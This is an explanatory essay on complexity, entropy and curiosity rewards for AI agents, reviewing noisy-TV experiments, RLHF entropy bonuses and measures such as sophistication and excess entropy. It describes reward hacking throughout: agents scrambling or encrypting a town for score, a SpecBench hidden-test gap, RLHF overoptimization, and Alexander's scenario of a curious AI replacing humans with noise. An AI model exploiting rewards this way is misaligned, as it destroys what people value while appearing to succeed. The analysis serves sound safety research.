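More capable systems don't always exploit their rewards more. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests. Strong and weak models alike passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger ones did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their two scores was smaller, though never zero. This result doesn't carry over well to complexity rewards. A working program also passes the visible tests, so a strong model loses no reward by writing one, whereas under a complexity reward a well-built town scores lower than random noise, however skilled the builder is.

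Designers who know the formula can find this fault without waiting for a powerful AI, by running gzip on a file of random bytes and on a picture of a town and comparing the results. People who judge the agent by its behavior won't notice the fault, and it is much harder to find if nobody wrote the formula down.

Scott Alexander described such a case in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), his reply to Musk's plan. He imagines that Musk's engineers reward an AI for every action that seems curious and punish it for every one that doesn't. The AI searches for lost Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the moons of Neptune, and passes every test of curiosity. But many different goals would have led to the same behavior in training, and the engineers can't tell which one the AI has acquired. If its version of curiosity rests on a mathematical definition of complexity,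 it might prefer humans to moon rocks and random noise to humans. In that case, it would behave well during training and later want to replace people with noise.

Alexander calls this scenario exaggerated. He claims more cautiously that under most formal definitions of curiosity, something very boring probably scores higher than anything people find interesting. His version doesn't require a complexity reward, only training that leaves the AI with a similar goal. That also makes it less certain, because an AI that learned its goal from examples might instead value lost cities and distant moons themselves, and then noise would not interest it.

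### Rewarding information about the original

Since a penalty for lost complexity ignores the replacement of one thing by another, a designer might reward the agent for information it keeps about the original world. One measure of that is

$$I(s_0 : s_t) = K(s_0) - K(s_0 \mid s_t),$$

the number of bits that the present state $s_t$ saves in describing the original state $s_0$. If the town is untouched, the present state determines it completely, and the measure is about 3,000 bits. If the agent flips a coin for every cell, the result is useless for reconstructing the town, and the measure drops to about zero. This reward does block plain scrambling.

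The agent can still encrypt the grid. It can flip a coin for every cell, record the results as a key, and reverse the color of each cell whose coin came up heads. The grid is now noise, because each cell is equally likely to be black or white whatever its original color. But anyone with the key can reverse the same cells again to recover the town. If the key is part of the measured state, the agent has kept all 3,000 bits of information about the town, and the grid still scores about 10,000.

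| Action | Complexity of the grid | Penalty for lost complexity | Information kept about the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the town alone | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Add a district on the field | 3,600 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Flip a coin for every cell | about 10,000 | 0 | about 0 |
| Encrypt the town and store the key | about 10,000 | 0 | 3,000 |

The designer could require the grid itself to contain all the information needed to reconstruct the town, with no key stored elsewhere. The agent could then replace the town with a compressed file describing it. If the shortest possible description is 3,000 bits, that file can't be compressed further and looks like static. It fills 3,000 cells, and the agent sets the other 7,000 by coin flips. The grid scores about 10,000 and meets the designer's requirement, even though the agent has destroyed the streets.

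In a real city, the equivalent would be to scan everything, store the scans and demolish the original. Similarly, Alexander expects a maximally curious superintelligence to scan all humans, vaporize them because they are inconvenient, and use the scans to run simulations.

Encryption had already served as a counterexample to a different reward. *unforeseen maximum* recounts a 2009 talk in which the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize the improvement in how well it can compress what it senses. He expected this goal to motivate science and art. Pure noise yields no reward under his rule because it never becomes more compressible. In the questions afterward, Yudkowsky suggested that the AI would get more reward by building a device that encrypts long runs of identical bits and then reveals the key. Data that had looked random would then compress to almost nothing,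 and the device could repeat this forever. More generally, the page argues that when designers add a penalty to exclude one bad plan, the next-best plan is often a similar one that the penalty doesn't cover.

Dmytry also considered encryption and came close to treating it as harmless. He wrote that if someone tells us a file contains the encrypted works of Shakespeare, we can assign it more complexity than random numbers, even though we couldn't tell the two apart in practice. That is a reasonable judgment about what the file contains, but an agent rewarded on this basis could encrypt every copy of Shakespeare and count them all as preserved.

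A reward for retained information becomes weaker still if the measured state is complete. Suppose the world is closed and its rules $f$ are reversible, so that a program can run them backward, and suppose $s_t$ includes the agent. Then

$$K(s_0 \mid s_t) \le K(f) + 2\log_2 t + c,$$

because a program that contains the rules and the number of steps can recover the beginning from the end. Burning the town would lose almost no information under this measure, as long as the sensors tracked every particle of smoke. The designer would have to require that someone could recover the town quickly and from visible features, and an encrypted town with its key still meets that requirement.

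A penalty on change itself would rule out both the fire and the encryption. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to compare the likely states of the world with those that would have occurred if the AI had never existed, and to penalize the AI heavily for the difference. Because this penalty compares the states themselves instead of their scores, it would distinguish static from a town even if both had the same score. It would also penalize the agent for building the new district, and it would work just as well without a measure of complexity.

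## What happened when agents were rewarded for entropy or surprise

Much of the experimental evidence on this argument comes from agents rewarded for surprise, which is closely related to complexity. Surprisal is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the outcome, so an outcome given one chance in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. The agent learns to predict its next observation, and its reward is the surprisal of what it actually sees. The agent therefore seeks out whatever it can't yet predict, which helps in a game or a maze where the designer's own reward is rare.

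Suppose the world produces outcome $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the model predicts it with probability $q_i$. Since $-\log_2 q_i = -\log_2 p_i + \log_2 (p_i/q_i)$, the average surprisal is

$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 q_i = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ depends only on the source, so learning can't change it. Learning can reduce the divergence $D(p\,\|\,q)$, which measures the model's error, to zero.

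In a maze where each turn always leads to the same place, the entropy is zero. Suppose the maze has 1,000 junctions, and each gives the agent 2 bits of surprisal on the first visit and none after that. The agent receives 2,000 bits in total from the maze. A screen that shows one of $2^k$ equally likely pictures at every step gives $k$ bits per step forever, even to an agent with a perfect model. With eight pictures, the screen gives 3 bits per step and exceeds the maze's total after 667 steps. If the agent could recolor the world of 10,000 cells by flipping a coin for each cell at every step, it would receive 10,000 bits each time.

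Unlike a complexity reward, which depends only on the surroundings, a surprise reward depends on what the agent already knows. Once the agent has memorized the town plan or a fixed grid of static, it earns no more reward from either, so only noise that keeps changing can keep rewarding it. Streets full of people also keep giving some reward, because nobody can fully predict people, but a screen of changing static gives more per pixel.

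An agent rewarded for surprise gets as much reward from changing pseudorandom static as from coin flips. The static's entropy is at most the length of its seed, but a model that can't find the seed never reduces its prediction errors.

### The noisy television

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents only for surprise in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents still scored higher than an agent that moved at random in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how they encoded the screen. In Breakout, a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and each missing brick makes the pattern less familiar. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times, so the agent learned to stay alive.

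Burda and colleagues suggest that rewarding surprise works in games because people design games so that seeking novelty leads to progress. In a version of Pong with curiosity-driven agents on both sides, this correlation held until the rallies became so long that they broke the emulator, which began cycling through random background colors. Advocates of complexity rewards rely on a similar correlation, between complexity and value, when they point to existing cities and forests.

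The team saw no attraction to noise in the games, so they tested for it in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward for reaching the room farthest from the start. An agent with only that reward never found the goal. When the team added a surprise reward, the agent usually learned to reach the goal every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

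In practice, the team used squared prediction error instead of surprisal. The two rank outcomes the same way if the model assumes normally distributed errors with a fixed variance. But the squared error that remains after learning is the variance of the outcome, not its entropy. Suppose a screen has 200 pixels, each black (0) or white (1). If every pixel follows its own coin flip, the best prediction is 1/2 everywhere, and the squared error is 200 × 1/4 = 50. If a single coin flip turns the whole screen black or white, the best prediction and the error don't change, but the entropy is 1 bit instead of 200. An agent rewarded for squared error in the pixels would therefore earn as much from a screen that flashes at random as from static.

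### Rewarding improvement in prediction

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, trace two kinds of curiosity reward to papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. One pays the agent for its prediction error, and the other pays it for reducing that error. Let $q_t$ be the model after $t$ rounds of training. The expected improvement from the next round is

$$\big[H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q_t)\big] - \big[H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q_{t+1})\big] = D(p\,\|\,q_t) - D(p\,\|\,q_{t+1}).$$

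The entropy cancels, so noise no longer provides reward indefinitely. Over all of training, the total reward from one source is at most $D(p\,\|\,q_0)$, the initial divergence. If the model initially gives every picture the same probability, coin flips provide no reward.

An agent observes only single outcomes, never these averages, so the result depends on how it estimates its improvement. Bhaskara and Wang tested this in a 30-by-30 grid where each cell shows a picture of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in the left half shows the same picture on every visit, while each cell in the right half shows 200 fresh coin flips. The agent starts just inside the noisy half and takes 35,000 steps while a neural network learns to predict the picture at each location. The agents with a reward moved at random on about 30% of their steps, and Bhaskara and Wang ran each method five times.

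| What the agent is rewarded for | Time on noise in the last 5,000 steps | Final error on the learnable cells |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | almost 100% | 7.11 |
| Unfamiliar pictures | 98.7% | 6.84 |
| One-step improvement | 67.8% | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random walk) | 57.4% | 2.35 |
| Unfamiliar locations | 47.2% | 2.22 |
| Rarely visited cells | 41.3% | 5.59 |
| Error above a noise level learned cell by cell | 68.0% | 1.91 |
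| Error above a noise level learned by a network | 29.1% | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise level | 4.7% | 1.74 |

The agent rewarded for prediction error had almost stopped visiting the learnable half by step 15,000. Its model ended with an error of 7.11 there, no better than the 7.07 it would get by predicting 1/2 for every pixel. The two rewards for unfamiliarity use random network distillation, in which the agent trains one network to imitate another with fixed random weights and receives the imitation error as its reward. The agent rewarded for unfamiliar pictures stayed with the static, because fresh static is always unfamiliar. The agent rewarded for unfamiliar locations divided its time about equally between the halves, since a location becomes familiar whatever it shows.

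The reward for one-step improvement did better than prediction error, but worse than no reward. The agent measured its error on a picture, trained on that picture, and measured the error again. Training usually lowers the error even when the picture is random noise, because the prediction moves toward the pixels the model has just seen. The next screen of noise is no easier to predict, but the agent has already received its reward. The experiment also replaced negative rewards with zero, so chance increases in error did not cancel out chance decreases.

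Bhaskara and Wang's method adds a second network, the critic, which learns to estimate how much error remains at each location after training. The agent's reward is its current error minus the critic's estimate. For the noisy cells, the estimate was within 5% of the true noise level by step 400. The model became more accurate with this reward than with any other that didn't use the true noise level, but the agent still spent 29% of its time on noise. An agent that knew the true noise level spent less than 5% of its time there, so errors in the critic's estimate caused much of the remaining attraction to noise.

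An agent that spends less time on noise doesn't always learn a more accurate model. The agent that sought rarely visited cells spent less time on noise than the random walker, but its model was much worse. The agent that learned a separate noise level for each cell spent two thirds of its last 5,000 steps on noise and still ended with a good model. Time on noise is the more relevant measure for someone worried about an agent's effect on its surroundings.

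Hou, An and Du (2025) propose a method called Learning Progress Monitoring in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. They train one network to predict observations and another to predict how large the first network's error was before its latest update. The reward is the second network's prediction minus the first network's current error on a new observation, which avoids measuring improvement on a picture the model has just trained on. For static, the difference averages about zero.

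In a small test with handwritten digits, one kind of transition always led from a 0 to the same 0, and another led from a 1 to a random digit from 2 to 9. Under the new method, the rewards for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. A second method, which estimates the amount of noise and subtracts it, took about 400 steps and gave the two transitions different rewards until then. A third method, which rewards observations unlike earlier ones, kept giving higher rewards for the random digits.

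Hou and colleagues then tested agents in a three-room maze with 2,176 reachable states. In one version, a wall of the middle room showed random pixels. In another, a random photograph replaced the agent's view whenever it chose to stand still. The agent rewarded for learning progress visited the most states in both noisy versions, averaging 1,434 with the random pixels and 1,340 with the photographs. Without noise, the agent rewarded for dissimilar observations visited slightly more states than the others, with 1,276.

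The photographs show that a reward for surprise doesn't specifically favor static, since each photograph has plenty of structure and only the choice of the next one is random. If there were $2^{16}$ photographs and the agent's model had memorized them all, each picture would give a reward of 16 bits. A frame of black-and-white static at the maze's resolution of 160 by 120 pixels would give 19,200 bits. An agent that can produce either would get far more reward from static, but an agent that has only photographs will still look at them.

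Noise also made a large difference when an agent drove a car in a valley. Hou and colleagues added a control that froze the car and replaced the agent's readings with random numbers. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 combinations and counted how many the agent reached.

| What the agent is rewarded for | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, in features tied to its own actions | 90.9% | 12.8% |
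| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Observations unlike earlier ones | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

The features in the first row come from a network trained to work out which action the agent took. In principle, they leave out anything the agent can't affect, such as a television that changes channels by itself. When an added control let the agent change the noise, coverage collapsed. The learning-progress method lost the least coverage when noise was available, but four of the six rival methods covered more than it did when there was no noise.

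These results support Schmidhuber's reply to the problem of noise, provided that the agent measures improvement on new data. But a reward for improvement doesn't give an agent a reason to keep a town. Once the agent has finished learning the town, it gets no reward from it, just as it gets none from static, so it could gain by replacing the town with something new that it can learn. The device that encrypts long runs of identical bits and then reveals the key would also keep producing reward.

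In all three studies, the researchers had put the noise in the environment themselves, on a wall, behind a button or in half of a grid. Switching it on took up the agent's time but damaged nothing. The experiments show that agents rewarded for surprise will go to a source of noise and often stay there. They provide less evidence about whether an agent would build such a source, which takes more skill than pressing a button.

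### A complexity reward in a strategy game

Buckley and colleagues hoped that a complexity reward would make an AI respect its surroundings, and they tested two. Both score an image of the environment. The simpler one, which they call visual entropy, counts the distinct pixel values in the image. Unlike Shannon entropy, it ignores how often each value occurs. In the world of 10,000 cells, it would give 1 to the blank grid and 2 to the checkerboard, the town and the coin flips.

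Counting the different colors in a full-color image favors noise, though an orderly image can score slightly higher. A 512 by 512 image has 262,144 pixels, and a common color format allows about 16.8 million colors. If every pixel has a random color, about 260,100 different colors appear, because some occur more than once. A chart that gives every pixel a different color, arranged in order, scores 262,144.

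The other reward, visual complexity, is the autoencoder score. It is the sum of the entropies of the network's feature maps, which record where various patterns appear in the image, and it doesn't depend on how well the network reconstructs the image. The network computes these maps before it compresses the image into 256 numbers, so the compression doesn't limit their entropy. Static produces feature maps that vary from place to place, so it won't necessarily score low.

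The test environment used graphics and unit statistics from the strategy game *Command & Conquer: Tiberian Sun*. In each battle, the agent saw an enemy unit and chose a unit to fight it. If its choice was more cost-effective, it won a square of terrain, which the program filled with units and buildings. If it lost, the program cleared the most recent square. After each battle, the agent received the score of the resulting image as its reward, plus a reward for survival at the end of the episode.

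For comparison, the team trained one agent on the survival reward alone and another that also received +1 for each battle won and −1 for each battle lost. They ran 250 training sessions for each reward. The agent with the visual complexity reward learned about as fast as the one rewarded for wins and penalized for losses. When an episode lasted 40 battles, the agent with the visual entropy reward learned clearly more slowly than those two, but still faster than the agent with the survival reward alone.

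The team worried that stronger units might have more intricate pictures, so they replaced the battles with Cartpole, a standard task in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. As long as the pole stayed up, the program added units and buildings to the same kind of image. This time visual entropy beat visual complexity, by a margin that grew with the length of the episode. It even beat the reward that tracked success directly. Buckley and colleagues suggest that random variation in the visual entropy reward helped the agent explore, which is useful in a simple task but not in the battle game. They did not test this explanation. Because the two tasks gave opposite rankings, the experiment doesn't establish which measure makes the better reward.

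The experiment also could not show whether either reward leads to scrambling. The program assembled every image from the same stock of terrain, units and buildings, added in a fixed order. The images ranged from bare ground when the agent played badly to a busy base when it played well. No choice of unit or movement of the cart could produce static. The experiment therefore shows that a complexity score can guide learning when success is the only way to raise it. Buckley and colleagues could have checked the measure itself by giving the autoencoder an image of static, but they report no such score.

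A direct test would reward an agent for the complexity of its surroundings, let it either build or scramble them, and record which it did. Neither the work of Buckley and colleagues nor the noisy-television studies included such a test. Researchers came closer when they rewarded an image generator for large JPEG files, because it could draw anything. It added high-frequency noise and sharp edges. But it was rewarded for pictures it made itself, so it had no existing environment to destroy.

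### Entropy rewards in language models

Researchers also reward language models for entropy, but they measure it in the model's choices or its text rather than in its surroundings. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a set of probabilities. The entropy of those probabilities measures how random the model's choices are, while the entropy of the token frequencies in a finished text measures how varied the text is. A model that always writes the same page of gibberish makes no random choices, though its text may be highly varied. Random choices can also produce good text, as when a model picks between two good sentences with equal probability, which gives its choices 1 bit of entropy.

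*TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies randomness in a model's choices. Designers often add a term for the entropy of these choices to the training objective so that the model keeps trying alternatives. This entropy is highest when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. The models in the paper have vocabularies of roughly 150,000 tokens, so the maximum would be about 17 bits per token, and the output would be the token equivalent of Shannon's random letters.

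A 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With up to 512 tokens per answer and no entropy term, it solved 64.12% of the problems. Adding an entropy term with a weight of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 64.1 percentage points, to about zero. The same weight lowered it by 30 points when answers were limited to 32 tokens. With a weight of 0.001, accuracy at 512 tokens fell by only 0.92 points, and a 7-billion-parameter model improved very slightly.

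Huang and colleagues explain the effect of length by the accumulation of small errors. If each token has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being one that ruins the answer, the chance that an answer of $T$ tokens survives is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^T.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, about 72% of 32-token answers survive, but only 0.6% of 512-token answers. Similarly, on competition mathematics, small entropy terms helped with short answers, but every weight tested hurt performance when answers could run to 4,096 tokens or more.

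The team's remedy is to reward entropy only among plausible tokens. One version uses the smallest set of tokens that together have 99% of the probability. It raised accuracy on Countdown from 64.12% to 66.96%. Some randomness therefore helps, as long as something other than entropy, in this case the model's earlier training, determines which options are worth trying.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, put the entropy term into the reward itself. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries. A separate network, trained on people's preferences, gave each summary $y$ of a text $x$ a score $r_\phi(x,y)$, and the model received

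$$r(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gave to its own summary, $|y|$ is the summary's length and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is the model's surprisal at its own text, per token. Without the division by length, the model could have raised it just by writing more.

At the learning rate where the usual method works well, models of all three sizes overoptimized, raising the learned score without writing better summaries. Slower training prevented this in the smallest model, but that model did about as well without the entropy bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not improve on its starting point at any of the six bonus sizes. The entropy bonus shrank over time in the stable runs and grew in the overoptimized ones.

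The usual method subtracts a penalty for departing from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Çağatan and Akgün point out that this penalty grows as the model drifts, pulling it back, whereas the entropy bonus grows as the model's text becomes less probable, pushing it further away. When they reversed the sign to reward low entropy, the smallest model became stable at the faster learning rate, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model did not. They ran each setting once and describe the link between entropy and overoptimization as a correlation. The study mainly concerns randomness in the model's choices. It shows that an entropy bonus doesn't reliably stop a model from exploiting a flawed score, but it doesn't show that the bonus turns summaries into random text.

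An entropy reward on the output can also be useful. In *ENTRA*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2026) wanted to shorten the reasoning of models that repeatedly check the same result. They rewarded the entropy of the text's token frequencies, divided by the maximum possible for a text of that length. They excluded tokens that a separate estimate marked as important, so that the model wasn't penalized for repeating a number it needed.

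Leaving that exception aside, a text of 16 different tokens has 4 bits of entropy, the maximum for 16 tokens, so its reward is 1. If the model writes the same 16 tokens four times, the entropy is still 4 bits, but the maximum for 64 tokens is 6, so the reward falls to 0.67. The model can recover the lost reward by cutting the repetition. With this reward, an 8-billion-parameter model's answers were on average 38% shorter on three English sets of mathematics problems and 54% shorter on three Chinese sets. Its average accuracy rose slightly, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 94.2% to 95.1%.

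The formula would give the same reward of 1 to any 16 different tokens in any order, including a random list. But Cai and colleagues also penalized the model for departing from its original behavior. This penalty would be large for a random list and much smaller for leaving out a fourth check of the same sum, which probably explains much of why the model removed repetition instead of writing nonsense. The original answers were also so repetitive that the model could raise their entropy considerably and still write sensible text.

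## Measures that separate structure from randomness

A designer could change the measure itself so that noise scores low, instead of adding a penalty to keep an agent away from noise. Aaronson and colleagues require the score to be low for both simple and random objects, and large only for objects that are neither. In the world of 10,000 cells, almost every possible grid is noise, so such a measure has to give almost all grids about the same low score and still distinguish a town from bare ground. It must discard the details of noise but keep those of a town. The proposals differ mainly in how they determine which details to discard.

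### Blurring the picture before compressing it

Aaronson and colleagues chose a measure they call apparent complexity. For an object $x$ it is

$$H(f(x)),$$

where $f$ is a smoothing function that removes incidental detail and $H$ is any of the standard measures. In practice they blurred a picture and recorded its gzip size.

"Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems: The Coffee Automaton" models cream mixing into coffee. The entropy of the cup only rises, but the cup is easy to describe at the start (a layer of cream on coffee) and at the end (a uniform mixture), and hard to describe in between. The first version of the model is a square grid with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. At each step, the program swaps one cream cell with a neighboring coffee cell. In the second version, any number of cream particles can share a cell, and every particle moves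 one cell in a random direction at each step.

To blur the grid, they replaced each cell with the average of a small square around it and rounded the result to one of three shades: mostly coffee, mixed or mostly cream. They used the compressed size of the original grid as the measure of entropy and the compressed size of the blurred grid as the measure of apparent complexity. In both versions of the simulation, entropy rose, while apparent complexity rose and then fell. Peak complexity grew in proportion to the grid's side length, and maximum entropy grew in proportion to its area.

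The rounding can create false complexity. If the cream thins out smoothly from top to bottom, some row lies on the boundary between two shades, and tiny fluctuations push its cells to one side or the other. That row then looks like static, which gzip can't compress. To counter this, the team used seven shades and changed any cell within one shade of its row's most common value to that value. This flattened the peak in the second version but left one in the first.

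A proof explains the flat curve. When particles move independently, and those that leave one edge of the grid reappear at the opposite edge, the expected amount of cream depends only on the row and the time. Averages over large enough squares almost always stay close to the expected values. A program that knows the side $n$ and the number of steps $t$ can therefore calculate the whole blurred picture, apart from one-shade rounding errors, and its Kolmogorov complexity is at most

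$$\log_2 n + \log_2 t + c.$$

For a grid of 100 by 100 cells after a million steps, that is about 27 bits plus a constant.

The remaining peak was probably also an error that better treatment of the border pixels would remove. A few days after the paper appeared, the probability theorist Brent Werness found a serious mistake in its experimental part. On June 3, 2014, Aaronson and colleagues announced that the swapping version never becomes complex either, which follows from a 2009 theorem about particles that can't share a cell. Particles that move at random and only block each other don't form large structures. The correction leaves the definition intact, but the study no longer provides an example of complexity that rises and falls.

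A better example had already come up in the comments on the blog post that presented the paper. The Ising model is a grid of tiny magnets that tend to align with their neighbors. The magnets all point the same way when the grid is cold and point at random when it is hot. At a critical temperature in between, they form patches of every size. Aaronson judged from a picture that the apparent complexity at this temperature is almost certainly large, and Carroll said that such patches are exactly what they mean by "complex".

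The Ising example also shows a problem with complexity rewards, because its patches are random. Apparent complexity has the same weakness as the blurry camera that recorded 100 blocks as light, gray or dark. Coin flips, the pseudorandom pattern, the checkerboard and the blank grid all score about zero, but an agent maximizes its expected score by choosing each block's shade at random. If the designer adds up scores from blurs of different widths, the agent can respond by painting random patches of several sizes.

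Blurring can also remove details that people care about. A blur wide enough to turn static gray also turns small print gray, so a page of Shakespeare and a page of random letters get about the same score. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of $f$ looks arbitrary and might reflect the investigator's prejudices. They answer that averaging over small regions suits physics, where neighboring things affect each other. This justifies the blur for a physical system such as a coffee cup, but gives no reason to think the same blur suits text.

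### Splitting a description into two parts

Kolmogorov proposed a method that doesn't require anyone to choose a blur. A two-part description of a string $x$ first specifies a set $S$ that contains $x$, and then says which member of the set $x$ is. The set captures the regularities, and picking out the member takes $\log_2|S|$ bits of remaining detail. Kolmogorov's structure function gives the least detail that can remain when the set itself costs at most $\alpha$ bits:

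$$h_x(\alpha) = \min\{\log_2|S| : x \in S,\; K(S) \le \alpha\}.$$

For a grid of coin flips, describing the set of all 10,000-bit strings takes a few dozen bits and leaves 10,000 bits of detail. Each bit added to the set's description removes at most about one bit of detail, so the total gets no shorter. For the town, the function drops steeply. Suppose the town's shortest program has 3,000 bits and finishes within a trillion steps. A program of perhaps 100 bits can run every program of up to 3,000 bits for a trillion steps and list all the grids they print. The town is on that list, which has fewer than $2^{3{,}001}$ entries, so about 100 bits of regularity reduce the remaining detail from 10,000 bits to about 3,000.

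Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel defined in the 1980s, is the size of the part that describes the regularities:

$$\mathrm{soph}_c(x) = \min\{K(S) : x \in S,\; K(S) + \log_2|S| \le K(x) + c\}.$$

The condition requires the whole two-part description to be within $c$ bits of the shortest possible one. Coin flips score a few dozen bits, as required for noise, because "all strings of this length" describes them as well as anything can. But if $c$ is slightly above 100, the list of grids shows that the town also scores at most about 100 bits. The same kind of list also bounds the score of the pseudorandom pattern.

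Aaronson and colleagues give a more general argument. Suppose a short program with access to coin flips produced $x$. Then $S$ can be the set of outputs about as probable as $x$. This set takes few bits to specify, and $x$ is almost certainly a typical member of it. They conclude that sophistication never becomes large for a coffee cup or similar physical systems. If the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe have short descriptions, the argument also applies to forests and cities, and everything particular about them counts as random detail.

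Highly sophisticated strings do exist. There are fewer than $2^{4{,}900}$ programs shorter than 4,900 bits, and some of them list a set of at most $2^{5{,}100}$ grids and then stop. Together these sets contain fewer than $2^{10{,}000}$ grids, so at least one grid is in none of them. Let $x$ be the first such grid in numerical order. A program can find $x$ given only the number of short programs that eventually stop, because it can run them all side by side until that many have finished. That number fits in 4,900 bits, so $K(x)$ is at most 4,900 plus a small overhead. Any set that contains $x$ and can be listed by a program shorter than 4,900 bits has more than $2^{5{,}100}$ members, which makes the two-part description too long. The sophistication of $x$ is therefore at least 4,900 bits, provided that $c$ and the overhead together stay below 200.

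Nobody could build this grid, because the search would take far too long. According to *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, the running time of the best program for a highly sophisticated string grows faster than any computable function of the string's sophistication. Logical depth measures this running time instead. By Chaitin's theorem, nobody can prove that a particular string has a sophistication above some fixed limit. A slight increase in $c$ can also reduce a string's sophistication from nearly the string's full length to a constant. Rewarding sophistication would not lead an agent to make static, but the agent would get almost no reward for anything it could make or protect.

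Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed a more flexible version in 1996, called effective complexity. They replaced the set with a probability distribution for which the object is a typical outcome, and the score is the length of that distribution's shortest description. Coin flips again score close to zero. The town's score depends on which of its features count as regularities. If a planner counts only the rules for laying out streets and houses, and these take 200 bits, the town scores 200 and the other 2,800 bits are incidental. If the planner also counts the position of every wall, the town scores 3,000.

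The philosopher James McAllister argued in 2003 that an object therefore has no single effective complexity. For data about the world, he said, the score depends on the investigators' interests. For a bare string of digits, it is close to zero, equal to the Kolmogorov complexity, or arbitrary, depending on the rule for picking out the regular part. Gell-Mann accepted that someone must judge which regularities are important. That may be acceptable in science, where investigators can state their purpose, but it undermines the case for a complexity reward. Its advocates wanted to avoid listing what people value, and a designer who specifies which regularities of forests, libraries and cities matter is writing such a list.

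### Why a hump between order and disorder isn't enough

A much simpler idea is to reward middle values of an ordinary measure of disorder. A commenter on the blog post about the coffee study by Aaronson and colleagues suggested the score $n/(n - 2K(x))$ for a string $x$ of $n$ bits. Aaronson replied that this becomes infinite for a string whose first half is random and whose second half is all zeros, although such a string is no more interesting than either half. The score suddenly turns negative if the random part grows slightly beyond half, and he asked what could be so different about 51% random and 49% random.

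A smoother hump, such as the score $K(x)\,(1 - K(x)/n)$, has the same basic problem. It is zero for the simplest strings and close to zero for noise. The town, at 3,000 bits, scores 2,100, while a grid that is half static and half blank scores 2,500, the maximum. An agent starting from the town could reach that maximum by scrambling about 2,900 of the town's cells.

David Feldman and James Crutchfield criticized such formulas in *Measures of Statistical Complexity: Why?* (1998). They agreed that a measure of structure should be zero for both perfect order and complete randomness, but argued that this isn't enough. A score that depends only on disorder adds no information beyond the disorder itself. A row that alternates black and white and a row that repeats a pattern of 1,000 cells both have zero disorder in the long run, so such a score gives them the same value. Feldman and Crutchfield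 wanted a measure whose definition makes clear what kind of structure it counts.

### Counting what the past reveals about the future

Crutchfield and his co-workers count memory. Suppose a source produces an endless row of cells. Let $h_L$ be the average uncertainty about a cell, in bits, when the observer has seen the $L-1$ cells before it, and let $h$ be the uncertainty that remains however many cells the observer has seen. The excess entropy is

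$$E = \sum_{L=1}^{\infty} (h_L - h).$$

The excess entropy $E$ is the number of bits that the entire past reveals about the entire future. A constant source has no uncertainty for the past to reduce, so $E = 0$. Each fair coin flip has 1 bit of uncertainty whatever came before, so $E = 0$ again. Noise therefore scores zero without the designer having to choose a function that peaks between order and randomness.

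Statistical complexity is the amount of information an ideal predictor must store. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same predictions about the future, and the statistical complexity is the Shannon entropy of these states. Constant and coin-flip sources each have one state, so both score zero. Excess entropy cannot exceed statistical complexity, because the causal state contains everything the past reveals about the future.

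We can approximate the town with a source in which 30% of cells are black, only the previous cell helps predict the current one, and 0.3 bits of uncertainty remain.

| Source | Remaining uncertainty per cell | Excess entropy | Statistical complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All white | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flips | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Town-like row | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Alternating black and white | 0 | 1 | 1 |
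| A fixed strip of 1,000 coin flips, repeated forever | 0 | about 10 | about 10 |

The repeated strip scores highest because a predictor has to track which of the strip's 1,000 cells comes next. A longer strip would score higher. On the finite grid, no practical estimate could distinguish a good pseudorandom pattern from coin flips, so the pattern would score close to zero. An agent rewarded for either measure would have no reason to produce fresh static, but it could get more reward by repeating a long strip of static than by building a town.

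Applying the idea to time instead of space has a similar result. Cosma Shalizi and two co-workers proposed measuring, for each cell, how much the events that could have influenced it reveal about the events it could influence. Aaronson and colleagues call this light-cone complexity and point out that it stays large for fully mixed coffee if only one particle moves at each step, because the past and the future then contain nearly the same random arrangement. So an agent could score highly by flipping a coin once for every cell and then holding the grid still. Over many runs, the grid's past would reveal 10,000 bits about its future, while the past of a town chosen at random from $2^{3{,}000}$ possible towns and left alone would reveal only 3,000 bits. The agent could also turn the grid into a 10,000-digit binary counter started at a random number, which would carry the same 10,000 bits forward.

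### Treating all random strings as one

In 2001 Russell Standish proposed letting an observer decide which differences count. People can't remember one screen of static well enough to distinguish it from another, so to them all such screens are effectively the same thing. For a description $x$ written in bits, Standish's measure is

$$C(x) = \lim_{\ell\to\infty}\big(\ell - \log_2 \omega(\ell, x)\big),$$

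where $\omega(\ell, x)$ is the number of $\ell$-bit descriptions that the observer treats as equivalent to $x$. The more descriptions count as equivalent, the lower the score.

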